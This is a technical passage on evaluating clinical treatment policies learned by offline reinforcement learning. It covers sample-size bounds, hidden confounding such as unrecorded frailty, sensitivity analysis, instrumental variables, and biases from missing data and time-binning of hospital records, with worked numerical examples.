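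In the state with 465 records, 376 patients survived, or 80.9%. Treatment A's survival rate is just below that average, C has too few records, and B qualifies, so the method recommends B. If A, B and C had only 40, 30 and 5 records, it would have deferred. However, a doubtful benefit does not make it defer. When every treatment has enough records, at least one must be as good as the average, so the method always recommends something, even if the differences between treatments are due to chance. A hospital could also require the difference to be statistically clear.

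Decision Points RL also makes better use of patients' later outcomes than methods that penalise uncertainty at every step. Suppose the 60 patients on B went on to follow 60 different courses. Those methods might reject B because each later state is rare. Decision Points RL can use the survival of 51 of the 60 as direct evidence about B, as long as clinicians handle the later decisions as before. In problems with few states, it also links decision points into a longer plan. The version for continuous measurements judges each recommendation as if clinicians will make all later decisions as usual. It estimates outcomes from similar patients, so its guarantee includes an allowance for the differences between them.

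Because changes are possible only at well-observed decision points, the proof has to deal with far fewer estimates. For problems with few states, Sharma and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ the loss is no more than

$$\frac{V}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{C(N)}{\delta}}$$

where C(N) is the number of state-treatment pairs with at least N records. States that hospitals rarely see add nothing to it. The table gives the threshold that each proof requires for 750 states, 25 treatments, V = 1 and ζ = δ = 0.05, supposing that 500 pairs reach the threshold in the last row:

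| Proof | About 100 decisions (γ = 0.99) | One decision (γ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Laroche and colleagues | 68 billion | 6.8 million |
| Wienhöft and colleagues | 3.2 billion | 317,000 |
| Sharma and colleagues | 37 million | 3,700 |

For long stays, even the lowest of these requirements is too high to meet. For a single decision, such as the choice of a first antibiotic, a large group of hospitals might have 3,700 records of a common treatment in a common state, but probably not for each of 500 such pairs. Tolerating a loss of only one percentage point would require 25 times as many records. The horizon affects the requirement more than the choice of proof does, which is another reason to change one decision at a time.

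Sharma and colleagues trained their method on 10 to 500 simulated trajectories from the ten-by-ten grid. On average it performed as well as the methods it was compared with, and its worst runs were better than theirs. It also learned good policies for several Atari video games from 100,000 recorded steps each, although the existing policy took the worst action half the time. A method that looks for a few important changes should do best when the existing policy makes large, systematic mistakes, as the existing policies in these tests did, but clinicians' mistakes may be smaller and harder to find.

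On intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, the method deferred more than 95% of the time with a threshold of 50. A policy that changes so few decisions can't do much for average survival. If it made recommendations for 5% of patients and improved their survival by two percentage points, overall survival would rise by 0.1 percentage points. The hospital couldn't realistically collect enough records to prove a benefit that small across all patients, so it would have to look for the benefit among the patients whose treatment changes.

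However, clinicians can read a short list of recommendations. For the state where B seems better than A, they may recognise that they mostly give B to stronger patients, which no count threshold would reveal.

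## Checking whether the records explain why each treatment was given

The sample sizes worked out so far hold only if clinicians gave the drug at random or for reasons in the records. In real hospitals, they often act on things nobody records. Suppose half of the hospital's 10,000 patients are frail, which staff can see at the bedside but don't chart. Frail patients have a 30% chance of dying within 30 days, and the others have a 10% chance. The drug has no effect. Clinicians doubt that frail patients would tolerate it, so they give it to 2% of them and 8% of the others.

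| | Patients | Deaths among treated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 5,000 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 1,470 of 4,900 (30%) |
| Not frail | 5,000 | 40 of 400 (10%) | 460 of 4,600 (10%) |
| All | 10,000 | 70 of 500 (14%) | 1,930 of 9,500 (20.3%) |

The hospital sees only the last row, where the drug appears to lower mortality by 6.3 points. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes how looking only at patients who received a treatment changes the mix of hidden traits. Here, half of all patients are frail, but only a fifth of the treated patients are. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication* because the reasons for giving or withholding the treatment also affect the outcome.

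The true gain in survival from treating everyone is zero, but from 10,000 records the hospital would estimate a gain of 6.0 points, with a 95% lower bound of 3.5. The proposal would therefore pass even the test for benefit. Adding more patients doesn't correct the error. The lower bound rises to 5.2 points with 100,000 records and to 5.7 with a million.

The same trait can make a harmful drug look beneficial. If the drug raised everyone's mortality by four percentage points, 18% of treated patients would die, which is still lower than the 20.3% among untreated patients. Treating everyone would cause 38 more deaths per 1,000 patients than present practice. With 10,000 records, the hospital would have about a 60% chance of wrongly certifying this policy as no more than one point worse than present practice, even though it set the error rate at 5%. With 100,000 records, it would almost certainly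 make this error.

None of the earlier safeguards prevents this. A separate test set contains the same bias as the training set. SPIBB counts 500 treated and 9,500 untreated patients, both far above its threshold, and proposes giving the drug to everyone. Zhao points out that cautious algorithms reduce extrapolation but can't recover a causal effect that the data don't identify.

If staff had charted frailty, the hospital could compare treated and untreated frail patients and would find no difference in mortality. To evaluate the proposal to treat everyone, it would give each treated frail patient a weight of 1/0.02 = 50 and every other treated patient a weight of 12.5. This would bring estimated mortality back to 20%, but the uneven weights would reduce the effective sample size from 500 to 320. Ruling out a one-point loss would take about 350,000 records, compared with 188,000 under the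 lottery.

### The assumptions and how they fail in hospitals

The usual methods of off-policy evaluation rely on consistency, on the absence of unrecorded common causes, and on coverage.

*Consistency* means that a patient's recorded outcome is the one that would have followed if the proposed policy had called for the recorded treatment. This fails if "treatment" means different things in the record and the policy. For example, Zhao notes that a recorded action may be an order that nobody carried out. Broad dose categories cause a similar problem. Gottesman and colleagues divided the doses of two sepsis treatments into quarters, and the top quarter covers a wide range because a few patients received very large amounts. Recommending "the top quarter" therefore doesn't specify how much to give. Consistency also requires that treating one patient doesn't affect another, which might be untrue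 if giving the drug to everyone kept nurses from other work.

At every decision, no unrecorded factor may have influenced both the treatment and the outcome. This assumption is called sequential ignorability or exchangeability. Among patients with the same recorded history, those who received a treatment and those who did not must have had the same prospects. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) describes this assumption as almost always false when nobody knows how the decisions were made. Clinicians rely on how a patient looks and on conversations, without coding either in the record. Emergency patients often have no earlier record at the hospital. An undiagnosed heart condition can delay the recognition of sepsis, and therefore antibiotics, and also make death more likely.

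Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022) report in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* that their algorithm consistently recommended vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, for sepsis patients close to death. Clinicians gave these patients the drugs about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. Families had commonly agreed with the doctors to stop extraordinary measures, but the training data did not include those decisions. An algorithm trained without them may treat the lack of the drug as the cause of death.

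Confounding can also make a good treatment look harmful, since sicker patients usually get more of it. When Gottesman and colleagues estimated policy values with a common weighting method, never giving sepsis patients fluids or vasopressors appeared better than every other policy, including the clinicians' own. The only patients whose records matched that policy had never needed either treatment. Matsson and Johansson (2021), in *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, got a similar result using four models of the clinicians' choices. Three of the four gave comparable estimates, and a hospital could easily have mistaken that agreement for confirmation.

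A popular informal check has the same weakness. It plots mortality against the gap between the dose each patient received and the dose the new policy recommends. Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve, with the lowest mortality where the two doses matched, for the policy being tested, for random doses and for no treatment, so the curve does not show that a policy is good. Patients who received large doses were sicker, and most policies recommend less than those patients received.

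Even recorded information can be lost when an algorithm condenses it into a state. For example, if a state groups frail patients with others, the algorithm can't account for frailty even though it was charted. Gottesman and colleagues grouped sepsis patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and repeated this with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, they agreed on 14%.

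Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistic can show that the records contain every confounder. The hospital therefore has to ask the people who made the treatment decisions. It could show them pairs of patients with the same recorded state but different treatments, and ask what might explain the difference. If they answer "this one looked too weak", the records are missing something important.

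#### Coverage and uniform practice

Coverage fails when clinicians all treat similar patients the same way. A hospital whose protocol requires a certain antibiotic for every patient with a certain infection will have no outcomes under the alternative, however closely its staff follow the evidence. Gottesman and colleagues observed that an algorithm tended to recommend minimal treatment for their sickest patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so minimal treatment, which almost nobody had tried, looked better than treatments with known poor results.

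Using more traits to explain why each treatment was given can make it harder to find treated patients in every group. If the hospital describes its patients by ten yes-or-no traits, there are 1,024 possible groups, with about ten patients in each. At a 5% treatment rate, roughly 60% of groups of that size would contain no treated patient. Using fewer traits would restore coverage but might omit frailty.

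If the records completely explain every treatment decision, no two similar patients received different treatments. Comparing treatments therefore depends on decisions that varied for reasons unrelated to the patient's prospects, such as which doctor was on duty.

### Estimating the clinicians' treatment probabilities

Clinicians don't record the probability that they would give a drug, so the hospital has to estimate it from their choices. Matsson and Johansson point out that the extent of coverage is then unknown too. If nobody in a group of 20 patients received the drug, the true probability could be zero or 5%, since a 5% probability would still leave all 20 untreated 36% of the time.

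Treatment probabilities estimated from small groups are imprecise. About 530 of the hospital's patients had the earlier complication, and about 26 of them received the drug. The estimated probability of treatment for this group is 5%, with a standard error of about one percentage point, so the treated patients' weights are uncertain by about a fifth. This might be tolerable for a single decision.

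Errors in the estimated probabilities multiply over a sequence of decisions. Suppose the estimate for one patient is a tenth too low at each of 20 decisions, for instance 4.5% instead of 5%. That patient's weight is then too large by a factor of 1/0.9²⁰, or 8.2. If the estimates for another patient are a tenth too high each time, that patient's weight shrinks to 0.15 of its correct value. The weights of two patients who should count equally would then differ by a factor of 55. Dividing by the sum of the weights corrects an error that changes every weight by the same factor, but it doesn't correct this difference between patients. Errors of the same size that vary randomly from one decision to the next partly cancel, and would typically change a patient's weight by a factor of about 1.6.

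Matsson and Johansson try to make the estimates easier to inspect. Their method represents the clinicians' policy with ten real past patients and predicts each treatment choice from the two most similar to the current patient. A doctor can review the ten cases to see where the proposed policy departs from practice. The predictions were about as accurate as those of standard models.

A model can be accurate in this sense and still give every patient the wrong weight. In the frailty example, each patient's true chance of receiving the drug was either 2% or 8%, but a model that estimates 5% for everyone is correct given the records. It would pass a calibration check because 5% of patients did receive the drug.

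### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

Since the hospital can't test for hidden confounding, it can instead work out how much there would have to be to change its conclusion. This is a *sensitivity analysis*. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use a common version that limits how far a hidden factor u could move the odds of treatment away from what the records suggest:

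$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a\mid s,u)\big)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,/\,\big(1-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big)} \;\le\; \Lambda$$

Here π_b(a | s) is the probability of treatment a given the recorded state s, and π_b(a | s, u) is the probability given both s and the hidden factor u. If Λ (lambda) is 1, there is no hidden confounding, and if Λ is 2, the hidden factor could at most double or halve the odds of treatment. In the drug example, the 5% chance based on the recorded state corresponds to odds of 5 to 95. The odds for frail patients are 2 to 98, lower by a factor of 2.6, and the odds for the others are higher by a factor of 1.7. So Λ must be at least 2.6 to allow for frailty.

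For a given Λ, one treated patient can stand for at most Λ times as many untreated patients as a simple comparison would assume. In the worst case, the treated patients who died stand for as many as possible. Mortality among the currently untreated, if they all got the drug, could then be as high as Λ × 14%. (This holds up to a Λ of about 6.) They now have a mortality of 20.3%, so extending the drug to a further share Δ of all eligible patients changes overall mortality by at most

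$$\Delta\,(0.14\,\Lambda - 0.203)$$

The table uses this to show where each conclusion reverses, assuming that clinicians keep treating the patients they now treat and that the hospital picks the extra patients at random from the rest.

| Proposed use | Estimated fall in mortality | Λ at which the benefit could be zero | Λ at which mortality could rise by one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 points | 1.45 | 2.88 |
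| 50% | 2.8 points | 1.45 | 1.61 |
| All | 6.0 points | 1.45 | 1.53 |

As with sample size, the claim of benefit is equally easy to overturn for every size of change, but the claim that a change is nearly harmless is much harder to overturn when the change is small. Frailty is strong enough to overturn every claim in the table except the claim that the 10% policy is nearly harmless.

These reversal points ignore sampling error. With 10,000 records, mortality among the treated could plausibly be as high as 16.6%, and the claimed benefit of treating everyone could then vanish at a Λ of only 1.22. A million records would raise that Λ to 1.42, but no number of records could raise it above 1.45. For a hospital thinking of collecting more data, this limit is probably the most useful result of a sensitivity analysis.

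The worst case can be far from the truth. At a Λ of 2.6, the worst-case mortality if everyone got the drug is 35%, but the true figure is 20%. The 35% is calculated as if all 70 treated patients who died were frail, when only 30 were. But the range would be much wider with no assumption about the hidden factor. The untreated patients might then all survive or all die if they got the drug, so mortality could be anywhere from 0.7% to 95.7%.

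#### Choosing a plausible limit

The analysis is only useful if someone can judge which values of Λ are realistic. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, describe a common approach that compares the hidden factor with recorded ones. If smoking shifts the odds of treatment by a factor of 1.5, and doctors don't believe any hidden factor is twice as important, an analyst might set Λ at 3. (Odds ratios multiply, so "twice as important" could also mean 1.5², or 2.25.) The hospital could also hide age or kidney function, one at a time, and measure how much each shifted the odds of treatment. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the doctors who made the decisions.

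*Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) describes the reverse approach, which starts from a treatment effect of zero and finds the least confounding that would make it possible. The paper suggests that when this minimum is small, the true effect is likely to be zero, or at least that the finding is sensitive to confounding. Only the second conclusion seems safe, because a minimum of 1.1 means that slight hidden confounding could explain the result, but not that such confounding exists.

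*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an estimate when the range of possible values is narrow and collecting better data when it is wide. But an analyst can always get a narrow range by choosing a small Λ, so a hospital should report the reversal point alongside any range.

A rougher calculation can be done with published results. If a single hidden trait raises mortality by the same amount in treated and untreated patients, the bias is that increase times the difference in how common the trait is between the two groups. Frailty raises mortality by 20 points, and 51.6% of untreated patients are frail, against 20% of treated patients. The bias is therefore 31.6% of 20 points, or 6.3 points, which is the drug's entire apparent effect. *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies* (Zhang and Small, 2026) also advocates a method that readers can apply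 with only an estimate and its confidence interval. In the example, the lower limit on the drug's apparent benefit is 3.7 points. A trait as dangerous as frailty would bring that limit to zero if it were 18 points less common among the treated.

#### When hidden factors affect every decision

Namkoong and colleagues use a simple construction to show how quickly the bias can grow. Half of the patients have a hidden trait. Those who have it survive and the rest die, whatever anyone does. At each decision, clinicians are slightly more likely to treat patients with the trait. In one version, the chances are 55% with the trait and 45% without it. Always treating and never treating would both give 50% survival. But among patients who happened to get the treatment every time, the trait becomes more common with each decision:

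| Decisions per patient | Recorded survival among those always treated | True survival if everyone is always treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 50% |
| 20 | 98% | 50% |

A bias that a hospital might ignore in one decision makes a useless treatment look almost perfect after 20 decisions, even with unlimited records. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that almost any evaluation based on past records is open to doubt when hidden factors can affect every decision.

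Namkoong and colleagues therefore study cases where a hidden factor affects only one known decision. In sepsis, a doctor might use unrecorded impressions to decide whether to start antibiotics, and the team then follows protocols based on charted measurements. They measure confounding by Γ (gamma), which compares the odds of treatment for two patients with the same record. Λ (lambda) compares one patient with the average for that record, so the same factor can have different values on the two scales. Frailty, for example, has a Γ of 4.3 and a Λ of 2.6.

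A crude bound divides every good outcome by Γ and multiplies every bad one by Γ. This is too pessimistic because it reduces the weight of survivors without giving that weight to anyone else. A better bound requires the adjusted weights to average 1. In the drug example, the apparent benefit of treating everyone could disappear at a Γ of 1.08 under the crude bound and at 1.57 under the better one.

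In a sepsis simulation with up to five decisions, the better method could show that starting antibiotics was the superior policy up to a Γ of 5.6, while the crude bound failed at 1.75. In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, with two decisions, the figures were 2.78 and 1.32. In another version of the speech therapy simulation, ordinary evaluation favoured the new policy even though it was worse. The better method showed that confounding with a Γ of 2 could account for the policy's apparent advantage. These results depended on knowing which decision was confounded, which the researchers knew because they had added the confounding to existing simulators. Namkoong and colleagues also found that beyond about ten decisions, poor coverage made estimation difficult in any case.

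Kallus and Zhou allow hidden factors at every step, provided that earlier treatments do not change them. A hidden factor may stay fixed, like a patient's income, or vary for reasons unconnected with treatment. Unrecorded confusion that a sedative makes worse would violate this assumption. Without it, they explain, the bounds might have to widen exponentially with the number of decisions. They prove that their bounds are as narrow as the assumptions allow, so more data would bring the estimates closer to the bounds but would not narrow them. They tested the method only on small artificial problems.

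#### A sepsis policy under worst-case assumptions

Bruns-Smith and Zhou adapt fitted Q-evaluation to this problem by replacing the ordinary average of predicted outcomes at each step with a pessimistic one. If Λ is 2 and the treatment is rare, the worst third of outcomes count double and the other two thirds count half. They assume the hidden factor is drawn afresh at each decision, depending only on the patient's current recorded state. Part of this assumption is testable, because if it holds, the current recorded state should be enough to predict the next one.

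They applied the method to intensive-care records of sepsis patients. The records covered the 72 hours after onset, with up to 11 decisions, each a choice among 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors. Death scored −1 and leaving hospital scored +1. A policy learned under the usual assumption of no hidden confounding had a strongly positive estimated value for most patients. When they evaluated the same policy with Λ at 2, its average worst-case value was slightly below zero, and for about 1,600 starting states the value was no better than that of certain death. A policy designed for the worst case had an average worst-case value above zero and about 1,000 such states. At a Λ of 3, even policies designed for the worst case had mostly negative values.

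Using zero as the threshold for a reversal favors the learned policy. If 20% of patients died and the rest left hospital, the average score would be 0.6, so the policy might stop looking better than ordinary care well before Λ reached 2. However, the bounds can be wider than necessary with more than two treatments. The results show that a moderate hidden factor, weaker than frailty in the drug example, could account for the policy's apparent success. They don't show that the policy would harm anyone, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou say they did not intend a medical analysis.

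The recommendations also changed as Λ rose from 1 to 2.5. The method recommended no treatment for many more patients, fluids alone for far fewer, and both fluids and vasopressors for more than ten times as many. If a recommendation changes that much under a moderate Λ, doctors should examine it before anyone relies on it.

An average can also hide which patients the bias affects. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) uses a sepsis simulator in which the records omit whether a patient has diabetes. Ignoring this omission led to inaccurate estimates, with much larger errors for patients with diabetes. The pooled records mostly reflected how patients without diabetes respond, so a policy learned from them would probably suit those patients better.

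### Natural experiments and instruments

Sometimes an outside event changes who gets treated. If a supply failure stopped the drug for a month, the hospital could compare all eligible patients in that month with those in the months before and after. Frailty would not distort the comparison unless the mix of patients also changed. But the hospital gives the drug to only 5% of patients, so even if it cut mortality by two percentage points among those treated, overall mortality would rise by only 0.1 points during the shortage. Detecting that rise would take an enormous number of patients, and a bad week of influenza could easily hide it.

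An *instrumental variable* is something that affects which treatment patients get but is otherwise unrelated to their outcomes. Suppose a rota assigns half of the patients to doctors who give the drug to 9% of their patients and half to doctors who give it to 1%. If the rota has nothing to do with frailty, both groups of doctors see equally frail patients, and the drug's effect is

$$\frac{\text{difference in mortality between the two groups of patients}}{\text{difference in the share treated}}$$

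If the drug does nothing, the numerator is zero on average, which is correct even though nobody recorded frailty. But the estimate is much less precise than under the lottery. With 10,000 records, the difference in mortality has a standard error of 0.8 points, and dividing by 0.08 increases that to 10 points. Under the lottery, the standard error was 1.84 points, so matching that precision would take about 30 times as many records.

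The division also magnifies any flaw in the instrument. If the doctors who prescribe more are also slightly better at spotting complications, and this alone lowers their patients' mortality by half a point, the drug will appear to lower mortality by more than six points, which is about as large as the bias from frailty. The hospital can check whether the two groups of patients look alike on recorded traits, but it can't fully test whether the doctors differ in other ways that affect mortality.

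*An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* (2022) applies instrumental variables to off-policy evaluation. Another option is to use proxies, recorded measurements that imperfectly reflect the hidden factor, as grip strength might reflect frailty. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* cites work that gets valid intervals from proxies under further structural assumptions. Bruns-Smith and Zhou object that proxy methods need assumptions nobody can verify and that the estimation is difficult. They see sensitivity analysis as the fallback when such assumptions don't hold.

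An instrument also provides evidence only about patients whose treatment depends on it. In the rota example, these are 8% of patients, assuming the doctors who prescribe more would treat everyone the others would. Another 91% would not get the drug from either group of doctors, and they are most of the patients whose treatment would change if everyone were given the drug.

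## Checking what timing, missing values and data release have removed

Charting a patient's frailty helps only if the analyst gets both the information and the time when the clinician had it. Suppose a nurse in the example hospital thinks at 13:50 that a patient looks worse, and takes blood to measure lactate, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen. The result, 4 mmol/L, arrives at 14:15. A doctor orders the drug at 14:30, a nurse gives it at 15:05, and by 15:45 lactate has fallen to 2. In many research datasets, this patient would have one row for 12:00 to 16:00, with an average lactate of 3 and a 1 in the column for the drug. Nobody could tell from that row that the nurse was worried, that the high reading came before the drug and the low one after it, or that 35 minutes passed between order and dose.

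### Which patients get measured

*Testing bias in clinical databases* points out that doctors order fewer tests for patients who are unlikely to have abnormal results, because tests cost money and are a burden. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* adds that the time of day of a test is also informative. Staff routinely draw blood early in the morning to have results ready for the ward round, so a sample taken at another time often means that someone was concerned. In some cases, the time of day when a doctor ordered a test predicted death better than the result did.

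Statisticians call this *informative missingness*, because the absence of a value is itself evidence about the patient. An analyst who drops incomplete records therefore keeps the sicker patients. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients with life-threatening disease (class 4 on the anaesthetists' scale) had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients (class 1), and medication orders on nearly seven times as many.

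Suppose staff measured lactate in 2,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients, and 600 of them died, compared with 1,400 of the other 8,000. If an analyst keeps only patients with a lactate value, the file shrinks to a fifth of its size and its mortality rises from 20% to 30%. If doctors treated both groups equally often, only 100 of the 500 treated patients remain. Filling in the missing values can be worse. Suppose the tested patients averaged 3 mmol/L and the analyst assigns that value to everyone else. A policy of treating patients with lactate above 2 would then give the drug to all 8,000 untested patients, even though staff had not thought them ill enough to test.

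Zhao warns that filling gaps in the data can erase the information they carry or create artificial trajectories. It is safer to keep the gaps and add a column that records whether and when staff took each measurement. This column partly makes up for the lack of a record of clinicians' reasons. But a policy that uses it depends on current testing habits. If the hospital began to measure lactate in everyone on arrival, the policy would treat every patient as if someone had been worried about them. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes control analyses that measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to a model's predictions. A hospital could similarly check how much a proposed policy's recommendations depend on which tests staff ordered.

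The file may also lack results that clinicians saw. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, a paper on reusing laboratory data, mentions home tests, which may be stored in a system that the treating clinician can open but the researcher can't.

### Orders and doses

A file may contain the order for a drug, the dose given, or both. Suppose a drug has no effect and doctors order it for 500 of 10,000 patients. Of those 500, 100 die, 20 of them before a nurse can give the drug. Of the other 9,500, 1,900 die, so mortality is 20% in both groups. An analyst who counts only delivered doses moves the 20 early deaths into the untreated group. Mortality is then 80 out of 480 (16.7%) with the drug and 1,920 out of 9,520 (20.2%) without it. The drug appears to lower mortality by 3.5 percentage points because patients had to live long enough to receive it to be counted as treated.

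Counting orders avoids this error and suits a policy that tells doctors what to order. But it understates the effect of the drug itself if staff didn't carry out some of the orders. If 100 of the 500 orders were not carried out, for reasons unrelated to the patients' prospects, a drug that lowers mortality by two points would appear to lower it by 1.6. Proving the benefit would then take about 81,000 records instead of 52,000. The evidence on rare harms would also be weaker, because only 400 patients had taken the drug. With no cases of liver failure, the upper limit on its rate would be 7.5 per thousand instead of six.

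### Treatments and measurements in the same block

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms expect decisions at regular intervals, so researchers usually divide irregular records into equal blocks of time, a step called *temporal resampling* or binning. Four-hour blocks are common in sepsis research. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 studies that learned treatment policies from health records and found that 43 used resampled data.

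If the analyst describes a patient using measurements from the same time block as the treatment, some may have been taken after the treatment. The algorithm then learns from information the doctor didn't have when choosing the treatment. The 2026 paper *Off by a beat*, by Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, examines how this *temporal misalignment* affects reinforcement learning for sepsis.

This can make a drug appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose half of the hospital's 10,000 patients have a high lactate when the doctor decides whether to give the drug, and 30% of them die. The other half have a normal lactate, and 10% of them die. Doctors give the drug to 8% of the first group and 2% of the second. The drug brings lactate down to normal within an hour but doesn't affect survival.

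| Lactate value in the file | Mortality with the drug | Mortality without the drug | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value before the decision | 30% if high, 10% if normal | 30% if high, 10% if normal | None |
| Last value in the same block | 26% if normal, no treated patients if high | 30% if high, 10% if normal | A rise of 16 points if normal |
| Value from the previous block, before any had risen | 26% | 19.7% | A rise of 6.3 points |

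In the second row, the drug has already lowered the lactate of the 400 treated patients who started with a high value. They are therefore grouped with the 100 whose value was normal from the start, which makes the drug seem to increase mortality. The hospital would also conclude that it had no coverage for patients with high lactate, although 400 of them received the drug. If the drug instead raised lactate harmlessly, all 500 treated patients would appear to have started with a high value, and the drug would seem to cut their mortality from 30% to 26%.

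According to Frost and colleagues, the recommended remedy is to describe each patient using data from the block before the treatment. This prevents the algorithm from using data recorded after the treatment decision, but it can also remove the reading that prompted the treatment, as in the third row. That reading then becomes a hidden confounder, even though staff charted it. The order of events also seems reversed, so a high lactate that led a doctor to give a drug appears to follow the drug.

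Frost and colleagues measured how often this reversal happens in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a hospital in Massachusetts. They used records of 12,238 patients who received insulin infusions in intensive care. In 39,342 cases, staff raised the insulin rate a median of 14 minutes after a high glucose reading. In 2,049 cases, they lowered the rate or stopped the infusion a median of eight minutes after a low reading. Binning reversed the apparent order of the reading and the response in more than 70% of these cases, and the share grew with the length of the block.

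Simple arithmetic explains why the share is so high. If two events are g minutes apart and a block lasts w minutes, with g less than w, the chance that both fall in the same block is

$$1 - \frac{g}{w}$$

Two events 14 minutes apart have a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour block, where their order is lost, and a 94% chance with four-hour blocks. Shortening the blocks therefore reduces the problem slowly. Averaging within a block also hides dangerous values. A patient whose glucose is 3 mmol/L at one point and 11 at another has been both too low and too high, but the average of 7 looks healthy.

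#### Policies learned from resampled records

To test how binning affects a policy, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US drug regulator accepts as a substitute for animal studies. They split 30 virtual patients into 18 for training, six for validation and six for testing. A competent but imperfect controller stood in for the clinician, and each insulin rate it chose lasted for a random period between ten minutes and two hours.

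The researchers recorded 10 million ten-minute steps and prepared the data in four ways. One version kept the real decision times, another treated every ten minutes as a new decision, and the other two averaged the data over blocks of two or four hours. They trained three algorithms 50 times each on every version, then let the resulting policies control insulin in the simulator at irregular intervals.

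With the real decision times, the two algorithms designed to improve on past practice clearly beat the controller. Every policy learned from four-hour blocks did worse than the controller, and up to 60% worse than policies learned from the unprocessed data. Fitted Q-evaluation, which predicts outcomes by working back from the last decision, did not reveal the failure when it used the same binned data, because it predicted returns 1.5 to three times as high as the policies achieved. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the unprocessed data.

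This matters for certification because the evaluation data had the same defect as the training data. Frost and colleagues fitted the evaluation model to the training patients' records, then applied it to the six test patients' starting states. Fitting it to other patients' records would not have removed the defect if those records had been binned the same way. A lower bound computed from such an estimate would have certified a policy worse than the controller, and more steps would have made the bound look more secure.

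The size of the loss may not carry over to hospitals. The simulated decision times were random, whereas doctors return sooner to patients who worry them. The simulator also tracked only a few measurements, so averaging one of them removed much of the information available to the algorithm. But the reversals in the MIMIC-IV data come from real patients, and errors of this kind would distort an algorithm's estimate of what insulin does.

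#### Choosing the time step

In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2026) compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours using an otherwise identical procedure. When they held the estimate of clinicians' behaviour fixed, steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable policies overall. The ranking changed with other choices in the procedure, so the result does not establish one correct step for sepsis.

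Shorter time steps also reduce the effective sample size, because 72 hours contain 18 four-hour decisions but 72 hourly ones. Researchers who want a narrow confidence interval therefore have a reason to prefer longer steps, even though the narrower interval may be centred on the wrong value.

The alternative is to keep the real decisions and the real time between them. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, proposed methods for this, since most algorithms assume fixed intervals. Frost and colleagues adapted fitted Q-evaluation in a similar way. For a decision that stays in force for a time Δt, the model learns to predict

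$$r + \gamma^{\Delta t}\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

where r is the outcome accumulated during that time, s′ is the patient's state at the next decision, and γ discounts later outcomes according to the clock instead of the number of decisions. A two-hour infusion then counts as one decision, not as twelve decisions of ten minutes each. Only one of the 50 studies in the review explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

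Decisions not to treat are harder to identify in hospital records than in a simulator. The records show when a drug was started, but often don't show when a doctor looked at a patient and decided to wait. An analyst who has only the start times can't tell whether a doctor decided to withhold the drug during an untreated hour or made no decision at all.

### Outcomes that go missing because of what they are

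Whether an outcome is recorded can also depend on the outcome itself. Patients who feel worse may skip a questionnaire, and a hospital may never learn of some deaths after discharge. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) studies outcomes that are *missing not at random*, meaning that this dependence remains even among patients with the same recorded state and treatment.

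Suppose 1,000 similar patients receive the same treatment, and a month later 500 feel well and 500 don't. When the hospital sends out a questionnaire, 90% of the first group answer and 50% of the second. Of the 700 answers, 450 are from patients who feel well, so the treatment seems to work for 64% of patients when the true figure is 50%. Sending the questionnaire to a million patients would not correct this error if the response rates stayed the same.

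Wei and colleagues recover the missing outcomes from what happens to the patient next. Suppose every patient later has a blood test, and the result is good for 80% of those who felt well and 30% of those who didn't. The hospital can estimate these two percentages from the 700 who answered. It then gives each patient who didn't answer a score of 1.4 if the blood test was good and −0.6 if it was bad. The scores work because they average 1 among patients who felt well (0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6) and 0 among the others (0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6). Among the 300 who didn't answer, 115 had good results and 185 had bad ones, so the scores add up to 161 − 111 = 50, which is the number of them who felt well. The estimate returns to 500 out of 1,000.

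The general version is a *bridge function* b, which must satisfy

$$\text{E}\big[b(s,a,s')\mid r,s,a\big] = r$$

where r is the outcome and s′ is the patient's next state. Wei and colleagues fit this function using patients whose outcomes are known, fill in the missing outcomes, and then run fitted Q-evaluation. They also allow the proposed policy to depend on whether the previous outcome was recorded, since a clinician may treat more cautiously when a result is missing.

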